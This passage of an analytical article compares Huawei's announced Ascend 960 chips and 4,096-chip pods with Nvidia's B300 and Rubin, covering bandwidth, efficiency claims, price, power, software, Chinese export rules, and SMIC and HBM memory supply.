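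Huawei says 5,500 Hi-ONEs replace 48,000 modules of 800 gigabits per second in a full 960E and save more than 550 kW. The count is right. Each engine carries as much data as nine modules, so 5,500 of them match 49,500. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) gives 40,000 instead of 48,000, apparently by mistake. The power claim is also plausible. The saving is 11.5 watts per module, and if that is 66% of what a module uses, the module uses about 17 watts, which is realistic. Huawei has not published the 960's power use, but at an assumed 1 kW per chip the processors would draw 4.1 MW, and the saving would equal about 13% of that.

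Fewer parts should also mean fewer breakdowns. Huawei says the system will run twice as long between faults and be available 99.8% of the time, which allows about 17 hours of downtime a year. These are targets, as nobody has yet run a 960E in commercial service.

### Testing the efficiency claims

All this is meant to raise MFU, the share of peak speed that goes into useful arithmetic. Huawei has given two figures for the gain in clusters of 100,000 chips. Wang said that a cluster of 4,096-chip pods had 2.75 times the MFU of one made from eight-chip servers, a figure DoNews attributes to a simulation by a Huawei laboratory. Yang said that UnifiedBus raises MFU from 20% to 35%, which is only 1.75 times as high.

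Both could be right if the simulation started from an MFU of about 13%. Yang did say that a typical mixture-of-experts model gets less than 20% at this scale. Alternatively, someone may have confused "rises by" with "rises to", because the two multiples differ by exactly one.

Wang's other figure, that communication takes more than 40% of training time in conventional clusters, provides a test. If chips spend a share c of their time waiting for communication, removing all the waiting makes training faster by a factor of

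1 / (1 − c).

If c is 40%, even a perfect network could improve performance by a factor of at most 1.67. A factor of 1.75 requires c to be at least 43%, and a factor of 2.75 requires at least 64%. Yang's claim is barely consistent with "more than 40%", and only if UnifiedBus removes nearly all of the waiting. Wang's claim requires either a much higher c than he described or gains from something other than faster communication. A bigger pod might provide some of those gains, for instance by letting engineers divide the model so that fewer chips sit idle.

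Eight-chip servers are also a weak baseline, because a buyer in 2027 would have larger systems to choose from. Huawei has already installed more than a thousand pods of 384 chips, and Nvidia sells racks of 72 GPUs. The 960E's gain over either of those systems would almost certainly be smaller.

Even so, the lower claim would matter a lot if true, because Huawei cannot make enough chips to meet demand. A cluster of 100,000 chips at 35% does as much work as one of 175,000 chips at 20%. No one outside the company has published measurements confirming either figure.

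### What distant chips can exchange

Before Huawei launched the 960E, Epoch AI raised a more basic objection to very large pods. A chip's link bandwidth is the rate at which it can send data into the network. In a small system with enough switches, every chip can simultaneously send data to any other at that rate. In the 8,192-chip Atlas 950 design, messages between distant chips pass through several layers of shared links, any of which may be congested.

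A better measure is bisection bandwidth, the total rate at which one half of a system can send data to the other half. Huawei doesn't publish this figure or the rate between pairs of distant chips, so Epoch AI concludes that outsiders can't judge how well Huawei's pods compete.

The 960E has a simpler, two-tier network, but its speed can still depend on the capacity of the links between cabinets. If a chip spreads its data evenly over the whole pod, 98% of that data goes to other cabinets.

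The number of Hi-ONEs allows a rough estimate of that capacity. An optical link needs an engine at each end. If the 5,500 engines cover both ends of the links between the cabinets and the central switches, those links can carry 2,750 × 0.9 TB/s ÷ 4,096, or 0.6 TB/s per chip in each direction. Each chip's own links carry 1.1 TB/s each way, so an exchange among all the chips would run at little more than half speed. If the 5,500 are only the engines at the cabinets' end, the capacity doubles to 1.2 TB/s per chip, which is enough for full speed. Huawei has not said which is correct.

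This matters a good deal for some jobs. In a mixture-of-experts layer, for example, each chip might have 4,096 tokens and send each of them, as 8,192 one-byte values, to 8 experts elsewhere in the pod. Each chip would then send 268 MB, which takes 0.24 milliseconds at 1.1 TB/s and 0.45 milliseconds at 0.6 TB/s. The results must also come back, and the exchange repeats in every such layer. Software can hide some of this time by running calculations during the transfers.

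Huawei has not replied to Epoch AI directly, but Liao's paper comes close to an answer. It acknowledges that bandwidth falls with distance and describes the aim as making the decline gradual, instead of the usual sharp drop at the edge of a cabinet. Xu said bandwidth between cabinets is up to 800 GB/s, four times his figure for traffic leaving an Nvidia rack. He did not name the system. If he meant the 950 and counted both directions, 800 GB/s is 40% of the chip's 2 TB/s.

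Liao then argues that AI training suits such a machine because its most frequent exchanges involve the fewest chips. When several chips share one matrix multiplication, they must combine results many times in every layer, so they should sit close together. Groups of chips that each hold a complete copy of the model combine their corrections only once per training step and can be far apart. Epoch AI agrees that good software could keep most of the heavy traffic local. Traffic from expert layers is harder to keep local because they send data among many chips at once, and Liao acknowledges that they depend on bisection bandwidth.

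For work that can't be divided this way, Liao recommends staying inside one pod, where treating all chips as equally distant "costs comparatively little". That claim is the point in dispute, and the paper has no measurements to support it. The only total it gives for the network is a "full interconnect of 400 Tbps" for a pod of more than 8,000 nodes. Shared equally, this would be less than 50 gigabits per second for each node, under 1% of the 8 terabits per second that Liao gives for a chip's links. The total is so low that it probably refers to something else, which Liao doesn't define.

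### Clusters of up to a million chips

Huawei says that 960Es can form clusters of 512,000 NPUs, or a million if the chips also connect through several parallel networks. These are limits of the network design, and Huawei has announced no customer for clusters of that size. The half-million figure probably comes from the formula that gives 15,488 chips for a 176-port switch, which gives 524,288 for Huawei's 1,024-port cluster switch. In 2025 Huawei planned to reach a million with at least 66 of the 15,488-chip pods, according to TechRadar's *Huawei throws massive 1-million NPU gauntlet at Nvidia and AMD*. It would now need about 244 of the 4,096-chip pods. Power supply may limit clusters to a smaller size, since Liao described about 200,000 chips as fairly conservative for one Chinese data-center campus. The largest cluster that Huawei says it is now deploying has 256,000 of the older 950s.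 It is the first big test of Peerium, Huawei's general design, in which all devices share memory addresses and have equal status, and programs have the same structure at every scale. Each group of chips computes, exchanges results and waits for its members to finish, and several groups together then do the same. This structure extends a model of parallel computing that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant published in 1990. Huawei's announcement on the press-release site WebWire says Peerium "breaks through the Turing paradigm", but Liao's paper calls it a continuation of John von Neumann's design for a single computer.

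## How the two chips compare with Nvidia's

Huawei's 960s are due several months after Rubin, Nvidia's newest data-center GPU, which began shipping in the third quarter of 2026. The table compares Huawei's targets with the specifications of Rubin and three older Nvidia chips. Rubin's figures come from Nvidia's product page, and those for the 960s come from ServerNews. Speeds are for dense computation, in PFLOPS, and link bandwidths count both directions. A dash means the maker has not published a clear figure.

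| | H100 | B200 | B300 | Rubin | 960DT | 960PR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First shipments | 2022 | late 2024 | 2025 | Q3 2026 | due Q1 2027 | due Q3 2027 |
| FP4 | not supported | 10 | 13.5 | 35 | 4 | 8 |
| FP8 | 2 | 5 | 4.5 | 17.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Memory | 80 GB | 192 GB | 288 GB | 288 GB | 288 GB | 192 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 TB/s | 8 TB/s | 8 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s | 9.6 TB/s | 2.4 TB/s |
| Link bandwidth | 0.9 TB/s | 1.8 TB/s | 1.8 TB/s | 3 TB/s | 2.2 TB/s | 2.2 TB/s |
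| Power | 0.7 kW | 1.0–1.2 kW | 1.1–1.4 kW | – | – | – |

The B200 and B300 columns describe different versions of the chips, which is the only reason the B200 seems faster in FP8. CUDO Compute's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin* gives the B200's speeds in Nvidia's liquid-cooled racks, while the 13.5 PFLOPS that Epoch AI uses for the B300 applies to eight-GPU servers. In a rack, the B300 reaches 15 PFLOPS in FP4 and 5 in FP8.

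Nvidia's headline speed of 50 PFLOPS for Rubin is a sparse figure, according to a footnote on its page. The dense figure is 35 PFLOPS.

Rubin's memory is also slower than Nvidia first planned. On 31 October 2026, Amir (2026) reported in *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* that the company had quietly edited its specifications. According to ServerNews' *NVIDIA скорректировала характеристики GPU Rubin, снизив пропускную способность HBM4 и NVLink* (2026), Nvidia cut memory bandwidth from 22 to 19.2 TB/s and NVLink bandwidth from 3.6 to 3 TB/s but left computing speed unchanged. This raises the 960DT's memory bandwidth from 44% of Rubin's to 50%. Nvidia cut memory bandwidth further in the eight-GPU server, to about 16 TB/s per GPU, and the 960DT would have 59% of that.

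| | 960DT against B300 | 960DT against Rubin | 960PR against B300 | 960PR against Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP4 | 30% | 11% | 59% | 23% |
| FP8 | 44% | 11% | 44% | 11% |
| Memory | 100% | 100% | 67% | 67% |
| Memory bandwidth | 120% | 50% | 30% | 13% |
| Link bandwidth | 122% | 73% | 122% | 73% |

The 960DT comes much closer to Nvidia's chips in memory bandwidth than in computing speed. It can do 417 FP4 operations for each byte it reads from memory, compared with about 1,700 for the B300 and 1,800 for Rubin.

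### What the ratios mean for each kind of work

This comparison again uses the model with 70 billion weights, with a 10,000-token prompt and every chip at its peak. For training, it assumes 15 trillion tokens. Each weight takes about six operations per token, two to run the model and four to calculate the corrections to the weights, for a total of about 6.3 × 10^24 operations. The last row shows how many chips would be needed to finish training in 30 days in FP8 if each reached 40% of its peak.

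| | B300 | Rubin | 960DT | 960PR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill in FP4 | 0.10 s | 0.04 s | 0.35 s | 0.18 s |
| Prefill in FP8 | 0.31 s | 0.08 s | 0.70 s | 0.70 s |
| Tokens per second for one user, 4-bit weights | 230 | 550 | 270 | 70 |
| Chips for the training run | 1,350 | 350 | 3,040 | 3,040 |

The 960DT would decode faster than the B300 and at half the speed of Rubin, including when serving many users with long conversations. With 150 users and 10,000 tokens each, the 960DT would produce about 5,100 tokens per second, compared with about 4,300 for the B300 and 10,200 for Rubin.

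The 960DT keeps its lead over the B300 only while the work needs fewer than 500 operations per byte, because beyond that the 960DT has reached its peak speed and the B300 has not. The 150-user example needs only about 75, since the chip spends most of its time reading caches. Short conversations and models with compact caches raise that number. So does spreading a mixture-of-experts model over many chips, which operators do partly to get more tokens through each expert. The 960DT would also fall behind if Huawei's software used memory bandwidth less than 83% as efficiently as Nvidia's does.

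Even the 960PR would take 1.7 times as long as a B300 to run prefill, and more than four times as long as Rubin. In FP8, it would take nearly nine times as long as Rubin. If the 960PR does use cheaper memory instead of HBM, that would be its attraction for prefill.

In 2025, Nvidia announced the Rubin CPX, a chip based on the same principle. SemiAnalysis' *Another Giant Leap* describes it as a prefill processor with 20 PFLOPS in dense FP4 and 128 GB of graphics memory at 2 TB/s. The 960PR would have 40% of its FP4 speed and more memory. But the five kinds of rack that Nvidia now lists for the Rubin platform include one for faster decode, the Groq 3 LPX, and none for the CPX. The nearest Nvidia product on sale is probably the RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell. Epoch AI thinks it resembles the 950PR, since both have 2 PFLOPS in FP4 and 1.6 TB/s of memory bandwidth. The 960PR would be four times as fast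 in FP4.

For training in FP8, a customer would need nearly nine 960DTs to replace one Rubin. The gap is smaller in BF16, the safer format, because Nvidia improved Rubin mostly in shorter formats and rates it at only 4 PFLOPS in BF16. Huawei hasn't published a BF16 speed for the 960. If it is half the FP8 speed, as on the 950, four 960DTs would match one Rubin.

### Three to four years behind

Epoch AI concluded before the September announcement that Huawei's chips trail Nvidia's by three to four years and will until at least 2030. It estimated Nvidia's peak speed at roughly 7 times Huawei's in 2026 and 17.5 times in 2027. It expected the 970, then due in late 2028, to be the first Ascend chip to come close to Nvidia's B200.

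Epoch AI doesn't say which chips its ratio of 17.5 compares, and two pairs would give exactly that number. Nvidia's Rubin delivers 35 PFLOPS in FP4, against 2 for Huawei's 950. Epoch AI expects Rubin Ultra, Nvidia's next chip, to be between one and two times as fast as Rubin. At the top of that range it would deliver 70 PFLOPS, against 4 for the 960.

Neither pair of chips is the right comparison for most of 2027. If the 960DT arrives in the first quarter, Huawei's fastest chip will have 4 PFLOPS instead of 2, and the 960PR should raise that to 8 in the third quarter. Rubin Ultra may be late. James (2026), in *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028*, relays a SemiAnalysis report that faults in a large circuit board had held up the rack designed for it. Nine days later, Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said the roadmap was intact, but Shilov (2026) points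 out in *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin* that he didn't address the delay. The chip could still ship in an older rack. Its specifications are also uncertain. Epoch AI's central estimate is 38 PFLOPS, barely more than Rubin, and reports of its memory range from 192 GB to 1 TB.

The comparison for 2027 is therefore most likely to be with Rubin. The table shows how many times as fast each Nvidia chip is.

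| | FP4 | FP8 | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| B300 against 950DT | 6.8 | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| Rubin against 950DT | 17.5 | 17.5 | 4.8 |
| Rubin against 960DT | 8.8 | 8.8 | 2.0 |
| Rubin against 960PR | 4.4 | 8.8 | 8.0 |

The earlier launch date halves Huawei's 2027 gap with Nvidia for about three quarters of a year, and the 960PR halves it again in FP4. In FP8, however, Huawei would still be further behind Rubin than the 950 is behind the B300. These ratios assume the chips meet Huawei's targets. If Huawei sells 960s with as many disabled cores as its current 950s, Rubin would be 10 to 11 times as fast as the 960DT.

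Huawei's lag behind Nvidia depends on the measure. In FP8, the 960DT matches the H100, which came out in 2022, so the lag is more than four years. It would have been about five under the earlier launch date. In FP4, the 960PR would reach 8 PFLOPS, the speed Huawei had planned for the 970 when Epoch AI compared that chip with the B200. It would do so five quarters sooner than planned for the 970, and less than three years after the B200 began shipping. The lag is shortest in memory bandwidth, where the 960DT would pass the B200 after little more than two years.

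Epoch AI's estimate that Huawei is three to four years behind Nvidia is therefore too high for FP4 and bandwidth, if Huawei keeps to its launch dates. For FP8, the estimate is if anything too low. Most training still uses FP8 or BF16, so the announced chips help Huawei least in training, where it is weakest.

It also doesn't change the manufacturing behind the gap. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep its twofold lead over SMIC in transistor density until 2030. Nvidia's Feynman generation, due in 2028, will reportedly stack its logic dies. According to Epoch AI's account of Huawei's plans, the first Ascend chip to do so will be the 990 in 2030.

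### Price and power

Neither Huawei nor its customers have published a price for the 960. Epoch AI considers $20,000 a reasonable assumption for the 950DT and uses $40,000 for the B300. At those prices, the B300 offers 3.4 times as much FP4 performance per dollar as the 950DT and the same memory bandwidth per dollar.

A price increase may have ended the tie in bandwidth per dollar. The Straits Times reported in September 2026 that Huawei had recently raised the 950DT's price by 60%, citing tight component supplies. If the $20,000 price predates the increase, the chip now costs $32,000, and Nvidia's chip offers 5.4 times as much FP4 compute and 1.6 times as much bandwidth per dollar.

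Rubin is much more expensive than the B300. Bernstein, an investment research firm, expects a 72-GPU Rubin rack to cost $9.1 million, according to a headline in Wccftech's *NVIDIA Shows Next-Gen Vera Rubin Superchip For The First Time*. That is about $126,000 per GPU, including its share of the processors, switches and cabinet. A Huawei system would match Rubin's FP4 speed per dollar if it cost about $14,000 per 960DT, including everything around the chip, and would match its memory bandwidth per dollar if it cost about $63,000. So Huawei has plenty of room to compete on price for decode and very little for training.

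Comparing the chips by electricity use gives a similar result. Nvidia says a 100 MW site can run 40,000 Rubins, or 2.5 kW for each, including cooling and everything else. Matching their FP8 speed would take 350,000 Ascend 960DTs, so each could use only 286 watts within the same 100 MW. That is less than half the power limit of the Atlas 350, which has a single, slower chip. Matching the site's memory bandwidth would take 80,000 960DTs, with 1.25 kW for each. That is conceivable, but Huawei hasn't said how much power the chip needs.

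### Racks of 72 against pods of 4,096

Huawei compensates for the gap between single chips by connecting more of them. One full Atlas 960E matches the FP8 speed of 6.5 Vera Rubin NVL72 racks, Nvidia's 72-GPU systems, but fills 70 cabinets. It has the memory bandwidth of about 28 of those racks and the memory capacity of 57, so it can handle a very large model with many long conversations much better than its FP8 speed suggests.

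The link speeds are harder to compare. In his September interview, Xu said that the latest NVL72 has 1.8 TB/s of bandwidth inside the rack but only 0.2 TB/s outside it, while Huawei's bandwidth between cabinets reaches 800 GB/s. He did not say whether he was counting one direction or both. His Nvidia figures match the Blackwell rack if he counted both directions, or the Rubin rack's original specifications, as given in *Vera Rubin NVL72* (chuanli11, 2026), if he counted one.

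Every figure in the table is per chip and for one direction, and the Rubin figures are Nvidia's current values. The last cell gives both readings of Xu's claim, assuming the claim applies to the 960E.

| | Chips | Inside the rack or pod | Between racks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB300 NVL72 (B300) | 72 | 0.9 TB/s | 0.1 TB/s |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | 1.5 TB/s | 0.23 TB/s |
| Atlas 960E | up to 4,096 | up to 1.1 TB/s | 0.4 or 0.8 TB/s |

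On the lower reading, Huawei has four times as much bandwidth between racks as Nvidia's Blackwell, but less than twice as much as Rubin. On the higher reading, it has 3.6 times as much as Rubin. Inside the rack, Nvidia is ahead, with 1.5 TB/s to Huawei's 1.1 TB/s. Nvidia's bandwidth is also more firmly guaranteed, because all 72 GPUs can send at full speed at once.

Xu said that Nvidia originally wanted to connect 256 GPUs but ended up with 72 because its links between racks were too slow, while Huawei connected 384 chips with the 910C. Epoch AI sees Nvidia's smaller size as more of a choice, since Nvidia could build a pod of thousands with a layered network like Huawei's if it accepted more complicated software, higher power use and more frequent failures. A Rubin rack has the computing power of 630 960DTs, so Nvidia's customers can run a job in one rack that Huawei's customers must spread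 over about 11 cabinets, including their share of the switches.

Both accounts can be true. Huawei's longer fast links are an advantage for models that don't fit in a rack, and Huawei also needs them more than Nvidia does. Nvidia also plans to link 576 Rubin Ultras across several racks using copper and optics, which Epoch AI now expects in 2028. Until then, Huawei's system should be larger but less dense than Nvidia's.

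### CANN against CUDA

Peak figures assume that software keeps the chip busy, and better software can improve performance as much as a new generation of hardware. Epoch AI cites a SemiAnalysis test in which the same GB300 rack, at about 35 tokens per second for each user, produced 1,920 tokens per second per GPU with one program for running models and 9,228 with another. Researchers outside Nvidia have spent years finding and fixing software inefficiencies on its chips, which gives the company an advantage that specifications don't show.

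CANN dates from 2018 and is much harder to work with. The best-known failure came when DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips. According to Epoch AI, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Liao told journalists in September that the software had still presented enormous obstacles two years earlier, and that CUDA had an overwhelming advantage because a whole generation of researchers grew up with it. He added that a great deal had changed in the past 18 months.

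Huawei has opened much of CANN's code and is connecting it to PyTorch, Triton and vLLM, which developers already use. The 950 can run many small threads in the way CUDA code requires. Wccftech's *Huawei Ascend 950PR Just Won Over Chinese Customers by Mimicking CUDA* names a new version of the software, CANN Next, as one reason buyers find the 950PR more attractive than earlier Ascends. It also reports that ByteDance and Alibaba planned to order the chip.

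The best evidence that Ascend's software works comes from inference. DeepSeek runs a large public service on the 950, has published the code and plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs at a data center in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times. DeepSeek had once given up on Ascend, so it probably wouldn't do this if the software still didn't work.

For training, the main evidence is Xu's statement that the 950DT had performed very well in tests with model developers. He may be right, but he was selling the chip, and the tests are not public. The Straits Times reported in the same month that leading Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, still trained largely on Nvidia's chips and used Chinese chips more for running finished models. The compiler faults that Zhang and colleagues encountered on the 950DT also give developers reason to be cautious.

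Epoch AI thinks CANN could become competitive, because Chinese developers short of chips have a strong incentive to optimize for Ascend and report problems. That process takes time, and launching the 960DT earlier does not shorten it. The chip should benefit from work on the 950, but programmers will have to tune their code for its much faster memory. HiF4 will also run on real hardware for the first time.

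### What Chinese buyers can legally get

Most of the Nvidia chips in the comparison are not for sale in China. According to The Straits Times, Blackwell GPUs are not directly available there, though smugglers bring in modest quantities of Nvidia's best chips. Chinese buyers' legal options have come from Hopper, the generation that includes the H100.

Washington stopped exports of Nvidia's cut-down H20 to China in April 2025 and reversed the decision three months later (Becher, 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). At the end of 2025, the US government also agreed to sales of the H200, an H100 with more and faster memory. In January 2026 it replaced an effective presumption of denial for the H200 with case-by-case review. Exporters must show that the sale won't reduce supply to American customers and that an independent US laboratory has tested the chips. Chinese buyers must have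 procedures for screening who uses the chips.

EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) describes licensing records that a US House committee released in November. By May 2026, officials had approved more than 879,000 of the 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips requested. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent could each buy 75,000 from Nvidia, and Baidu 43,000. All entries are marked "Approved, not shipped".

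China's own government was the other obstacle. RTHK (2026) reported in March that Chinese authorities had approved the H200 but that nobody knew when it could enter the country. In July a US official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived, according to *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries under Chinese import licences in August, but most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

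Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in its third quarter, or about 80,000 chips at an assumed $30,000 per GPU. On 17 November it said it was no longer shipping them and had left them out of its forecast, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). In December 2026 a Chinese company may therefore be unable to buy an H200 from Nvidia even with a valid US licence.

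The H200 is the best Nvidia chip that mainland Chinese companies have been able to import legally, so it is a fairer comparison for them than Rubin. The 950DT column shows the version used in the Atlas 950 SuperPoD.

| | H20 | H200 | 950DT as sold | 960DT target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP8 | 0.3 PFLOPS | 2 PFLOPS | 0.9 PFLOPS | 2 PFLOPS |
| FP4 | not supported | not supported | 1.8 PFLOPS | 4 PFLOPS |
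| Memory | 96 GB | 141 GB | 96 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 4 TB/s | 4.8 TB/s | 4 TB/s | 9.6 TB/s |
| Link bandwidth | 0.9 TB/s | 0.9 TB/s | 1.7 TB/s | 2.2 TB/s |

The 950DT is much slower than the H200 in FP8 and has less memory. The 960DT would match the H200's FP8 speed, have twice its memory and bandwidth, and support FP4, which the H200 does not. If Huawei disables some cores, as it does on the 950s it sells, the 960DT would have 80% to 90% of the H200's FP8 speed and still twice its bandwidth. A developer with working CUDA code might still prefer the H200, particularly for training.

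AMD's MI325X, which the same US rule covers, is a stronger rival on paper. It has 2.6 PFLOPS of FP8 compute and 256 GB of memory at 6 TB/s, so it would be faster than the 960DT in prefill and training but slower in decode. US officials approved at least 300,000 AMD chips for Chinese companies, including ByteDance and Kuaishou, but the records don't show whether AMD has delivered any.

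## Whether Huawei can make enough of them: supply from September to December 2026

Huawei sells every Ascend it can make, so the number of 960s that reach customers will depend on its suppliers. Each 960DT needs logic dies, probably from SMIC, and a large amount of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Memory is the tighter limit. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume in late November 2026.

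### Logic dies from SMIC

If SMIC makes the 960 on N+3, the same process as the 950, each chip will need about twice as much compute silicon as a 950, in either two dies of about 800 mm² or four of about 400 mm². Epoch AI uses the Kirin 9020, a 137 mm² Huawei phone chip, to show how much die size affects yield. If 70% of Kirin 9020 dies work, SMIC's process has about 0.26 defects per square centimetre, and at that rate only 12% of 800 mm² dies would work.

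The table applies the yield formula used earlier for the 950 to several assumed defect rates. The last two columns give the number of 300 mm wafers SMIC would have to process each month for Huawei to make a million 960s a year.

| Defects per cm² | Yield at 400 mm² | Yield at 800 mm² | Wafers a month, four small dies | Wafers a month, two large dies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 67% | 45% | 2,800 | 4,200 |
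| 0.2 | 45% | 20% | 4,200 | 9,300 |
| 0.26 | 35% | 12% | 5,300 | 15,100 |
| 0.4 | 20% | 4% | 9,300 | 46,300 |

*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a SemiAnalysis forecast, puts SMIC's total capacity for 7-nanometre and better processes at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and calls this estimate conservative. At the Kirin's defect rate, a million 960s would use 7% of the 2027 capacity with small dies and 19% with large ones. SMIC also has to make phone chips and rival AI chips on these lines, and only some of the lines run N+3. But Huawei would need fewer wafers if it again sold chips with some cores switched off.

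Assembly adds losses. Suppose each die or memory stack has a 98% chance of surviving when a packaging firm attaches it. A 950DT, with two compute dies and four memory stacks, would be intact 89% of the time. A 960DT with four compute dies and eight memory stacks would be intact 78% of the time, and each failure would waste twice as much memory.

SMIC could therefore probably supply enough dies for several hundred thousand 960s a year, and perhaps far more. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to stop being the bottleneck by the end of 2025. They calculated that Huawei could have made more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had had enough memory. They also pointed out that in trade talks with Washington, China had asked for looser controls on HBM but not for access to TSMC or lithography machines.

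### The memory a 960DT needs

The 950DT has four HBM stacks, according to Huawei documents that Epoch AI cites. In the full version, each stack holds 36 GB and delivers 1 TB/s. Huawei hasn't said how many stacks the 960DT will have, but eight of the same size would provide its 288 GB. To reach the 9.6 TB/s target, each would have to deliver 1.2 TB/s, which is about the limit of HBM3E, the memory generation in Nvidia's B300.

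CXMT, the most likely Chinese supplier, is not yet producing HBM3E in volume. It planned to launch the older HBM3 in the first half of 2026 but had not ordered mass production around the time of the Semicon China 2026 trade fair, according to Wccftech's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock*. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that by late October CXMT had sent HBM3E samples to several Chinese chip designers and expected to begin limited production within two months. Only 20% to 30% of its output was usable, compared with about 70% at South Korea's SK Hynix, the market leader.

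One of Reuters' sources said CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3 in tests. HBM3 delivers about 0.8 TB/s per stack, so eight stacks would give a 960DT 6.6 TB/s, almost a third below the 9.8 TB/s target. Twelve shorter stacks of 24 GB each would reach both that bandwidth and the target capacity of 288 GB, but they would need a much larger package.

CXMT has plenty of factory capacity. Notebookcheck puts its output at about 200,000 wafers a month, with 350,000 due by the end of 2026 and a long-term goal of 600,000. SemiAnalysis expects less than a tenth of CXMT's 2026 capacity to go to HBM. Moving more to HBM would be expensive because ordinary memory is selling very well and, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production*, an HBM3 die is three to four times as large as an ordinary one.

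More wafers alone would not be enough, because an HBM stack also needs a base die to route its signals and precise packaging to join its layers. ChinaTalk's *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* predicts that each of these will hold CXMT back at a different generation of HBM. Better yields may help sooner than new factories. If CXMT matched SK Hynix's 70% yield, it would get nearly three times as much HBM3E from the same wafers.

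It is unclear how much of this affects Huawei's own memory, HiBL and HiZQ, because the company has not disclosed where or how it makes either, according to a Reuters story carried by WDEZ. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* suggests that CXMT might make them, or Huawei with partners. Huawei is evidently getting HBM for the 950DT, so either a Chinese supplier is further along than outsiders know or some of the memory is foreign.

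### Korean memory and how it reaches China

Huawei has so far relied on foreign memory for its Ascend chips. Chinese buyers imported about 13 million HBM stacks before the US controls took effect at the end of 2024, 7 million of them from Samsung in the final month, according to Patel and colleagues. That was enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the remaining stacks in 2026. The 960DT could not have used this memory anyway, because most of it is HBM2E, which is too slow and comes in stacks of only 16 GB.

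Huawei apparently wants newer Korean memory for the 960DT. In November 2026, The Information reported that Huawei had told some customers the chip would mostly use HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix (report summarized in Stan, 2026, *HBM smuggling*). US rules bar both companies from selling this memory to China. Huawei has also asked some customers to find the memory themselves.

One smuggler described a way to exploit a gap in US export rules. The United States bans exports of HBM on its own, but whether a finished chip package can be exported depends on its processor. The smuggler's company designs processors too weak for data centers, and packaging firms in Taiwan, South Korea and Southeast Asia attach Korean HBM to them. The packages go to Hong Kong as ordinary processors, and couriers carry them into mainland China in luggage and car trunks. Workshops there heat the packages until the solder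 softens, remove the memory and throw the processors away. Many of the memory stacks crack or warp along the way.

A broker in Shenzhen said that one HBM3E unit now costs about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. At that price, the eight stacks in a 960DT would cost about $32,000, almost as much as a complete 950DT card. Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for the 950DT in September, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). A 960DT built with smuggled memory would have to sell for far more than that.

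The evidence for this trade comes mostly from anonymous sources. TechRadar, which Stan quotes, noted that the report gives no shipment volumes, seizures or company names. Samsung and SK Hynix say they follow the export rules, and SK Hynix says it has not supplied Huawei since 2020. Still, the account fits what is known about CXMT. Huawei needs fast HBM3E in early 2027, and no Chinese company has shown that it can make this memory. Korean memory might also help explain how Huawei brought the 960DT forward by three quarters, since Huawei would no longer have to wait for a Chinese supplier, but this is conjecture.

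### Epoch AI's estimate for 2026

The most detailed public estimate of Huawei's output comes from Epoch AI and predates the September announcement. Epoch AI estimates how much memory Huawei can get from each source, divides that by the memory in each chip, and converts the result into H100-equivalents using peak FP8 speed (or FP16 speed for the 910C, which has no FP8). The table gives its median estimates of units for 2026. The last column is calculated from the chips' announced speeds.

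| Chip | Source of memory | Units | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 379,000 |
| 910C | Stockpile and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 348,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 121,000 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 888,000 |

Epoch AI's own estimate of Huawei's output is 880,000 H100-equivalents. It estimates that Nvidia will ship 5.9 million chips in the same year, equivalent to 23 million H100s, so Huawei's output would be less than 4% of Nvidia's. The share would be 6% at most, at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals. Using the performance of the slower 950 versions that Huawei has put on sale would lower the estimate for Huawei to about 800,000 H100-equivalents.

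The total number of chips is better supported than the mix of chip types. The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends in 2026. Patel and colleagues had predicted fewer than a million without more foreign HBM. Most of the difference comes from the 950PR, which uses slower memory that they had considered unsuitable for leading models.

The weakest part of the estimate is the 240,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM, which would need about a million good stacks. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make about 2 million in 2026, while AI Frontiers expected Chinese companies to make enough for 600,000 chips with eight stacks each, or 4.8 million. The reports from October and November suggest that even Epoch AI's figure may be too high. If so, Huawei will either make fewer 950DTs or use more smuggled memory.

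Epoch AI calls its smuggling estimate highly speculative. It looked for unusual jumps in the revenue of CoAsia and Faraday, two Samsung distributors that allegedly smuggle HBM, and assumed a price of $15 per gigabyte. That was reasonable when a stack cost several hundred dollars. At $4,000 for a stack of 24 or 36 GB, the price is $110 to $170 per gigabyte, so the same money now buys much less memory.

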